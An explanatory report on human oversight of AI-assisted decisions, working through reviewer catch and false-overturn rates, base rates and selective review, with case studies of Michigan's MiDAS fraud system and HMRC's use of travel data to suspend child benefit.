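# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Decisions: What Goes Wrong Without It

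## What human oversight of an AI-assisted decision is

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which software supplies a score, a match, a recommendation or an answer. Welfare offices use such software to look for fraud, police forces to identify suspects, health insurers to judge how much care a patient needs, and companies to answer their customers. Human oversight means that a person monitors the system, judges its outputs and can change or stop them. European law requires it for high-risk uses, and many ethics guidelines recommend it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on how well oversight works as mixed: in some studies people catch automated systems' errors, and in others they let errors through or overrule correct outputs.

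### A benefit claim, step by step

Suppose a woman named Anna loses her job and claims a housing benefit. The benefits agency gathers data about her, including tax records that list wages from a bakery in another city, where a different woman with the same name works. A statistical model, which the agency trained on old claims, uses the data to compute a probability of 0.83 that the claim is fraudulent. This is above the agency's threshold of 0.70, so the software pauses her payment and sends the file to a reviewer, the person who checks the system's output in a given case. The reviewer finds wages that Anna did not declare and confirms the flag. The agency refuses the claim. Anna appeals, and an appeals officer telephones the bakery and discovers the mistake, but her money arrives eleven weeks late.

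So the chain runs from data to model output, threshold, review, action and appeal. Anna is invented, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chain like this for advances, which people can request while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud, an employee reviews the high-risk requests and decides, and the claimant can appeal. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) reports that the outcome of the review goes back into the algorithm. If a reviewer's mistake leads the agency to record Anna's claim as fraud, engineers may later train the model on that record.

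The flag on Anna's claim is a false positive, an alert for something that is not there. It was caused by corrupt data, which means records that are wrong, missing, outdated, attached to the wrong person or tampered with. The model may have worked as its makers intended, since undeclared wages would be a sensible sign of fraud if they were hers. The review failed because the reviewer looked at the same tax record that had raised the score. The appeals officer made an independent check, using evidence that did not come from the system or the data it used.

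Reviewers can also go wrong through automation bias, a tendency found in many experiments to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This problem needs a different remedy. DWP's reviewers receive no risk rating, do not learn that the model sent them the case, and get a control group of requests mixed in with the high-risk ones. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an outside account by a campaign group, describes a similar mix and concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review. These measures protect against automation bias, but they would not have helped Anna, because the baker's wages would still have been in her file.

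### Where a person can stand in the chain

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. One case can contain several decisions, and a human may be in the loop for only some of them. In Anna's case, a person had to approve the refusal of her claim, but nobody had to approve the pause in payment that first left her without money.

With a human on the loop, outputs take effect by themselves while a person watches and can step in. The software would refuse Anna's claim at once, and an officer following the day's refusals on a screen could reverse it. In review after the fact, a person looks at the decision only later, if the claimant appeals or an auditor samples the file. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person having judged the case. It need not involve anything people would call AI, since a fixed rule that refuses every claimant with recorded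 wages above a limit is enough.

Usage of these terms varies. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a human on the loop as someone who can reverse an action after it happens, so its term also covers some of what this report calls review after the fact. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, such as a hypothetical system that grants aid to families, because harm to a person's rights can be hard to undo. As Anna's case shows, an agency can pay arrears after eleven weeks but cannot easily reverse an eviction.

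*Principles into Practice*, a military ethics guide, warns that people often speak of "the loop" without defining which loop they mean. An official who approves the fraud threshold once a year is in a loop, but does not judge anyone's claim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts such roles into layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight follows results over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The layers can catch different errors. Someone who studies a year of flags might notice that people with common names are flagged too often, which nobody would see from Anna's file alone.

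DWP's description shows that whether a human is in the loop can depend on which decisions one counts. The department states that there is "no automated decision making by the model", and in the same record compares the flagged requests with others "approved automatically". Both statements can be true if a person decides every request that the model flags while other requests can go through without one. On that reading, a human is in the loop for refusals but not for many approvals. This seems defensible, because a wrong refusal hurts a claimant more than a wrong payment hurts the state, but it means that a fraud the model misses may go unreviewed at this stage.

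The forms also differ in how much a person's answer can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine: a program that can stop and put a question to an outside source, here a human. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to halt the program does not count. This gives three arrangements:

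- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real question, and the person can only let it run or stop it.
- In endpoint action it asks exactly one, at the end, and the answer becomes the result.
- In involved interaction it asks more than one, and person and program work in turns.

A reviewer who could correct Anna's wage record and run the model again would be in an involved interaction. Chiodo and his co-authors think this arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point. They are arguing about what is possible rather than reporting measurements, and they accept that people do not behave like abstract oracles. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent in theory to choosing from a list of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of answers, but a person can sensibly do only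 the first.

### Four conditions for an effective check

None of these positions guarantees that the person in it will do any good. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Someone can reliably avert a harm only if they have an action available that would avert it, know of both the danger and the action, are able to carry it out, and want to. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from this and hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four are met. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, adopts the same conditions.

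Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. Anna's reviewer lacked it because the reviewer had no way to see how the bakery's wages had got into the file. Sterz and her co-authors note that the EU's AI Act lists the system's output, but not its input, among the things an overseer must be able to understand. An overseer needs to look at the input when the data are corrupt.

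Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A reviewer only appears to have this power if the stop button does not work or the workplace routinely ignores their objections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

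Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Lack of sleep can take it away, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A reviewer who reaches Anna's file as the last of two hundred on a night shift may have the authority to act and the evidence on the screen, but still not take the evidence in.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they aim to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and her co-authors imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Performance targets are a more ordinary cause of unfitting intentions. According to the EDPS, many employees working on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, processed notices without proper review because management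 rewarded volume over accuracy.

EDPS treats Robodebt as a failure of intentions. One could equally argue that staff under such targets had no time to learn the facts, which would make it a failure of epistemic access. The conditions overlap and can be counted differently. In a talk summarised in the seminar report, Langer and Sterz merge power and self-control and list three conditions.

A deeper problem is that the word "sufficient" is vague. The vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different knowledge and powers, and Sterz and her co-authors treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But after any missed error, one can say that the reviewer's knowledge was not sufficient, so the definition can explain every failure afterward while predicting few of them. It works better as a checklist for designing a review or working out why one failed. Gaube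 and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That requires measuring the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate) and the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes (the false-overturn rate).

### No reviewer, a powerless reviewer and a capable one

People arguing about human oversight often fail to distinguish three situations. In the first, software refuses Anna's claim and nobody reviews the decision. In the second, somebody reviews it but cannot judge the case or cannot change the result. In the third, the reviewer can find out that the wages belong to another woman and can release the money.

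A reviewer who can change a decision and one who cannot leave the same entry in the agency's log: a name, a time and the word "confirmed". *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO asks elsewhere whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, a test that rubber-stamping fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people nominally make under the influence of a system's recommendation.

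A powerless reviewer may in one respect be worse than none, because everyone believes that somebody has checked the decision. The agency then has less reason to test its model, a danger the EDPS also points out, and Anna has less reason to think an appeal is worth the trouble. When harm comes to light, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame.

The distinction also limits what we can conclude from a bad outcome. A capable reviewer might have prevented harm that a powerless one did not, but adding a reviewer where there was none might not have helped. AESIA suggests that organisations test which kind of reviewer they have with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to see whether staff catch them.

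### Why organisations take the person out

There are serious reasons not to have a person review every request. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take roughly 145 full-time staff; at an hour each, it would take almost 900. Until it had the model and other data-driven controls, the department required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. That wait harms people who cannot pay their bills. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, and that the requests it flags and a person then approves take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. AESIA accepts that a person often cannot check every action in systems that handle far more of them.

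The other attraction of automation is consistency. Two reviewers may treat identical claims differently, and one reviewer may be stricter before lunch than after, whereas a fixed scoring model gives the same data the same score. The ICO accepts that automation can help employers handle large numbers of applications more efficiently and consistently, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. But this consistency also means that a faulty model repeats its error in every similar case.

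EDPS also takes an older argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the machine is better, it is hard to see what the check could add. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the data that the machine had, and much weaker when the reviewer is an appeals officer who can telephone for evidence that never entered the system.

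## How a human check changes the number of wrong decisions

Reviewers correct some of a system's wrong outputs, but they also change some right ones to wrong. A check reduces errors if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which depends on the reviewer's skill and on how many wrong outputs there are to find. This partly answers Bainbridge's puzzle about what a check can add when the machine is better than the person.

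### The error rate after review

Let e be the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-overturn rate. A decision can end up wrong in two ways. Either the system errs and the reviewer fails to correct it, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of cases, or the system is right and the reviewer changes its output, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. Therefore:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

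Without review the error rate is simply e. So review helps only if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the condition:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. At an error rate of 5% it is 19, so the check reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one.

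Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly change 2% of right ones, a ratio of 30. For 10,000 cases, the results are:

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs left uncorrected | Right outputs wrongly changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 (5.8%) |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 (2.4%) |
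| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 204 (2.0%) |

The same reviewers, working equally well, cut errors by about a fifth when the system is wrong 5% of the time but more than double them when it is wrong 1% of the time. Review has no net effect on the number of errors when the system's error rate is e = f/(c + f), or about 3.2% here, where c is the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. At 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm, because 10,000 decisions contain only 100 errors to catch and the reviewer would add 198. So if an agency buys a better model without changing its review procedure, a review that used to reduce errors can become the main source of them.

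I chose those values of c and f for illustration, and real ones can be much worse.

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every flag changed the result, reviewers like these would reduce errors only for a system that is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. They flagged larger errors more often, catching 55% of those off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

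The catch rate may also fall as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the last few errors of an accurate system may be the hardest to catch. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, expects the gap between the AI alone and the AI with a human to widen as systems get better.

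### How readily a reviewer should overrule

Reviewers are not stuck with one pair of values for c and f, however. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they demand before acting (their criterion). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, sensitivity is

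d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Reviewers with a catch rate of 60% and a false-overturn rate of 2% have a d′ of about 2.3.

Suppose a manager tells these reviewers to be more suspicious, but they get no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they now catch 80% of the wrong outputs, they also wrongly change about 7% of the right ones. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is then 7.8%, compared with 5% without review. With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewers should instead be more reluctant to change outputs. If they wrongly changed only 0.2% of right outputs, they would catch just 28% of the wrong ones, but the error rate would fall slightly, from 1% to 0.9%.

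Checking a very accurate system need not do harm, provided that reviewers overrule it only on strong evidence. To judge how strong the evidence must be, they need to know roughly how accurate the system is, and many will not. An independent check helps differently, by making reviewers better at telling the system's correct decisions from its wrong ones. The officer who telephoned the bakery about Anna's wages did not have to become more suspicious of the software in general.

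This also affects how an organisation should test its reviewers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors people catch. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The forced-error test that AESIA suggests would measure c but not f unless staff also saw correct outputs.

### When one kind of error costs more

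Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose an agency's software recommends refusing 10,000 claims, wrongly in 100 cases, and that a wrongful refusal does 10 units of harm and an undeserved payment does 1. Without review, the total harm is 1,000 units. At the original rates, reviewers correct 60% of the wrongful refusals and overturn 2% of the correct ones, which leaves 40 wrongful refusals and adds 198 undeserved payments, for a total of 598 units. Review more than doubles the number of errors but reduces the harm by 40%. In this example, review reduces the total harm whenever a wrongful refusal is more than 3.3 times as bad as an undeserved payment.

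The result reverses for 10,000 recommended approvals with the same error rate. Review prevents 60 undeserved payments but causes 198 wrongful refusals, so it does far more harm than it prevents. This somewhat supports arrangements like DWP's, in which people decide the flagged requests and others can go through automatically.

The same trade-off appears in medicine when two readers examine the same image. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared an AI system with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients. Combining their findings detected more of the abnormalities but produced more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to order an unnecessary scan.

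Checking also takes the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. If the check catches every error and adds none, it saves time overall when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. In the paper's experiment, where the reviewer was an AI model, partial checks caught much less. The model found 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

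### Base rates

Even when software has a low overall error rate, most of its alerts can be wrong if what it looks for is rare among the cases examined (a low base rate). Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else. It produces about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alerts point to the wrong person.

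A seller could truthfully describe this software as 99.9% accurate, but its false alerts outnumber the true ones because almost no one in the crowd is wanted. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same software would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones.

Base rates also affect where a reviewer is useful. Since 92% of the alerts are wrong, almost any reviewer of them will do more good than harm. Officers who catch 60% of errors would dismiss 60 of the 100 false alerts and seldom dismiss a true one, although 40 innocent people would still be stopped. If the same officers examined all 100,000 faces and wrongly changed 2% of the right outputs, they would flag about 2,000 innocent people. However, officers who review only alerts cannot find the tenth wanted person, who did not trigger one.

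### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

An organisation can use the same idea to send people the cases in which the system is least sure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, supplied a probability for each statement, and participants could search the web. The accuracy of each arrangement was:

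- 68.9% when people decided every case without the AI's assessment
- 72.3% when people decided every case with it
- 73.3% when the AI's assessment settled every case
- 74.9% when people decided only the cases to which the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%

The last arrangement also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. People helped when the AI's confidence was low, but did worse than the AI when its confidence was high, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The gain may not last. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of that summer, the best division of cases between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

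Selective review cannot catch errors that the system makes confidently. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) studied software that reads eye scans and recommends whether to give an injection. The software made 47 errors in 412 examinations. Sending the 89 examinations with middling scores to a person would have put 22 of those errors under review. The other 25 were in cases the software would have decided alone, and in 20 of them it failed to recommend an injection the patient needed. But the error rate was about 25% in the cases with middling scores and 8% in the rest, so reviewers as unreliable as those in *EduPanel* could reduce errors in the first group and add errors in the second.

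Choosing the cut-off also takes evidence. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had a second AI component score answers to questions about financial reports. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the permitted 5% error rate or released at most 1.3% of answers. A rule set using expert judgments of sample answers could release about 24% without review, with an error rate of around 1.2%. Such tests cover only the cases sampled, so they may not protect someone like Anna if wrong records become more common later.

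### One fault, many cases

The formula gives an average, and very different patterns of error can have the same average. Twenty clerks who each make occasional slips might get 1% of cases wrong, with their mistakes affecting different people for different reasons. Software that misreads every hyphenated surname might also get 1% wrong, but all of its mistakes affect people with those surnames.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* says that AI can produce errors "at a scale and speed beyond human capacity". A clerk who misunderstands a rule and handles 20 files a day can get at most 100 wrong in a working week. A fault that affects one request in 500 would produce 2,800 wrong decisions a year across DWP's 1.4 million annual advances. Greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce the total. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful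 approvals rise by 50%.

Repeated errors can also be harder to notice. When one clerk in an office misreads a rule, colleagues may decide similar files differently, and the inconsistency can reveal the mistake. Faulty software treats similar files the same way, so the first sign of an error may be complaints. Only people who realise something is wrong will complain, and each complaint may look like an isolated case. People who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain.

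When the same fault recurs across many files, capable reviewers are more likely to catch it at least once. If each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of spotting the fault, the chance that it escapes notice in all twenty of twenty files is about one in 90 million. Once it is caught, engineers can correct it everywhere, but only if somebody connects the corrections instead of fixing the files one at a time. If the fault is invisible on the reviewer's screen, the catch rate for it is zero in every file, whatever the average catch rate is.

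### Do people and machines do better together?

Experiments can test whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

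The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was mainly in tasks where participants chose among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too imprecise to rule out zero. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

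One study in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI accuracy of 73% for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the formula gives the same threshold for each: reviewers needed a ratio c/f above 2.7 to improve on the AI alone. They exceeded that ratio with birds but not with hotel reviews, probably because people who know a subject better also know better when to trust themselves.

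Most of these experiments predate today's systems, and their results vary widely around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. The researchers' audits of the agents' work were small.

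Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This correlation across studies does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but that would make sense, because a person who handles the parts the AI does badly has less opportunity to spoil the parts it does well.

Pooling separate opinions is another alternative to having one person overrule the machine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

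## How corrupt data leads to wrong decisions when no one checks it

Pooling the opinions of people and machines helps when they make different mistakes, but if they all rely on the same wrong record, they will probably all make the same mistake. Corrupt data led to thousands of wrong decisions in two large benefit schemes, one in Michigan and one in Britain, and official reviews later counted many of them.

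### How data go wrong

Anna's benefit claim can illustrate five ways in which data go wrong:

- **Missing:** Anna sends the agency a letter saying that she has never worked at the bakery, but nobody adds it to her file.
- **Outdated:** Her file lists wages from a job that she really had but left before she claimed.
- **Wrongly matched:** The wages belong to another woman with the same name. Police face the same kind of error when software links a suspect's photograph to the wrong person.
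- **Misused as a stand-in:** The file correctly gives her earnings for a three-month period, and the agency treats them as evidence of what she earned in one particular week.
- **Tampered with:** Somebody alters the file, perhaps to hide a theft.

Software can catch some of these errors. A simple rule could reject wages dated before Anna was born, for example. But the bakery's wages are plausible, and her file would look the same if she had worked there and concealed it, so no calculation that uses only the file can tell the two situations apart. A model that had learned how often such records are wrong could lower her fraud score, but it would lower the score equally for everyone with a file like hers, including people who were hiding wages.

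A reviewer who has only the file is in the same position. They will clear honest and dishonest claimants with identical files equally often, so the catch rate for those files equals the false-overturn rate. By the earlier formula, reviewing those files reduces errors only if more than half of their flags are wrong.

A language model can also miss false entries, even though it can compare them with a great deal of general knowledge. That knowledge does not include personal details such as which of two women worked at a bakery. Models can also fail to recognize false medical claims. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that put 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. The models' safety filters could not reliably distinguish true medical claims from invented ones that used familiar clinical language.

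### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

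MiDAS cost $47 million and took over records from a 30-year-old mainframe. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it searched for fraud in claims as old as 2007. In many cases, both the fraud finding and the penalty were fully automated. Michigan's fraud penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the sum in question, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused also faced criminal charges. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, and that some went bankrupt.

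Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, presents evidence that the agency had failed to import some of its old records properly. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this. The evidence comes mainly from consultants' reports and judges' rulings on claimants' appeals.

Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013 and reported this to the agency. MiDAS, which apparently did not have his report, later produced a finding of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's own representative confirmed that Kester had reported the facts accurately and conceded that he had committed no fraud.

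New documents could also fail to reach MiDAS. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate archive of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read, so his information had no effect on the decision. A judge reversed the fraud finding in January 2015.

In other cases the original evidence was gone. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor that monitored the project for the state, wrote in May 2014 that for some converted cases "source documentation is often no longer available". An employee who opened one of those files to check the computer's work might have found nothing to compare it with.

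The agency also misread wage data that it did have. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged that employers had reported wages by the quarter, and that it later discovered some claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Suppose a roofer earns $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other five. If the agency spreads the total evenly, he appears to have earned $400 a week while claiming to be out of work, even though his employer's figure and his claim are both correct.

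Judges were describing the import problem in their rulings by the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped issuing automatic findings. But each ruling corrected only one case, and only about 7% of the findings reached a judge. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that went through appeals and 62,784 that were never appealed.

One reason may be that people did not understand the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. People who do not know that the agency's software never received their fax have little reason to send it again.

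### What the reversals can tell us

In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The large difference is some evidence that investigators prevented errors, but it doesn't show how many, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random. If it referred the more doubtful cases, investigators started with more errors than the computer-only group contained, and the table understates their effect; if it referred cases with stronger evidence of fraud, the table overstates it. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so the table omits any claimants whom an investigator cleared at the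 time, and we cannot use it to calculate what share of errors investigators caught.

Even after a referral to a person, a later review overturned 44% of the findings that nobody appealed, which is troubling in itself. Some investigators may have had only the records that MiDAS had.

The 85% figure also does not mean that 85% of the data were corrupt. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases the computer could have correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. The agency had in effect treated a discrepancy in the records as evidence of dishonesty, but a wage record cannot show whether somebody lied or misread a form. The distinction mattered to claimants because an honest mistake did not justify a fraud penalty. It also leaves room for judgement,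 and reviewers working for a new leadership, after years of public criticism, may have read doubtful cases more generously than their predecessors would have.

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier and smaller group of cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that the agency had reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016 and was turning to about 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August the agency counted 40,195 computer-only cases and 22,589 with some staff involvement, so the boundary between the two groups seems to have moved as well. The 85% figure is the better one to use because it covers about twice as many computer-only cases.

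The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The agency kept using MiDAS after 2015 but required trained staff to make any finding of fraud.

### Travel records and child benefit in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare claimants' details with airline passenger data and report those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

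The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the flaws in these data. The matching used only flights, so people who flew out and came back by ferry, or landed in Dublin and drove home to Northern Ireland, could appear never to have returned. Airlines also send passenger details before departure, so a family that cancels at the last minute looks like one that left. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC knew about many of these limitations, and the Home Office had advised it that the data were only a starting point for further enquiries.

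HMRC tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before it contacted anyone, experienced staff looked up the matches in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. If a woman had apparently left the country in January but a shop in Leeds was still paying her in April, they could take her off the list. This required judgement because, for example, a company pension does not show that someone is working in Britain, and a director's salary is weak evidence that the director lives there. The check was independent because the evidence came from employers, not airlines. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

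HMRC had planned to use staff with similar experience for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. HMRC considered the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operational staff, analysts and policy officials made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risk. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments in every one.

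HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff made each of the 23,794 suspensions, following guidance, so the decisions were not fully automated. But staff no longer began by checking the payroll records.

By mid-October, anxious claimants were telephoning in large numbers and newspapers were reporting on the scheme. HMRC brought back a simplified PAYE check by the end of the month and reinstated 5,327 payments as a result. As of April 2026, the two stages compared as follows:

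| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share of those suspended who were eligible or later cleared | 39% | 59% |

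Dropping the check cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared, whether before or after suspension. Other things changed between the two stages. The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search made it more likely that a family's absence was long over or had ended before the child in question was born. HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants through, and the simplified PAYE check was more lenient than the original.

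The last row of the table is more useful for judging the check, which was meant to prevent needless suspensions. Without the check, HMRC would have suspended another 527 payments in the pilot, and 46% of suspensions, instead of 39%, would have hit people who were eligible or whom the check would have cleared. The rollout reached 59%, so on these figures the missing check accounts for perhaps a third of the increase from 39%. If HMRC had run the simplified check before the rollout's suspensions, it would have spared 5,327 families, but 8,829 eligible ones would still have lost their payments for a time.

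The check could not help many of those families because PAYE does not cover the self-employed or people without a job. The Detail reports that most cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits. In Northern Ireland, the fault lay instead in the routes that the travel data covered. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible.

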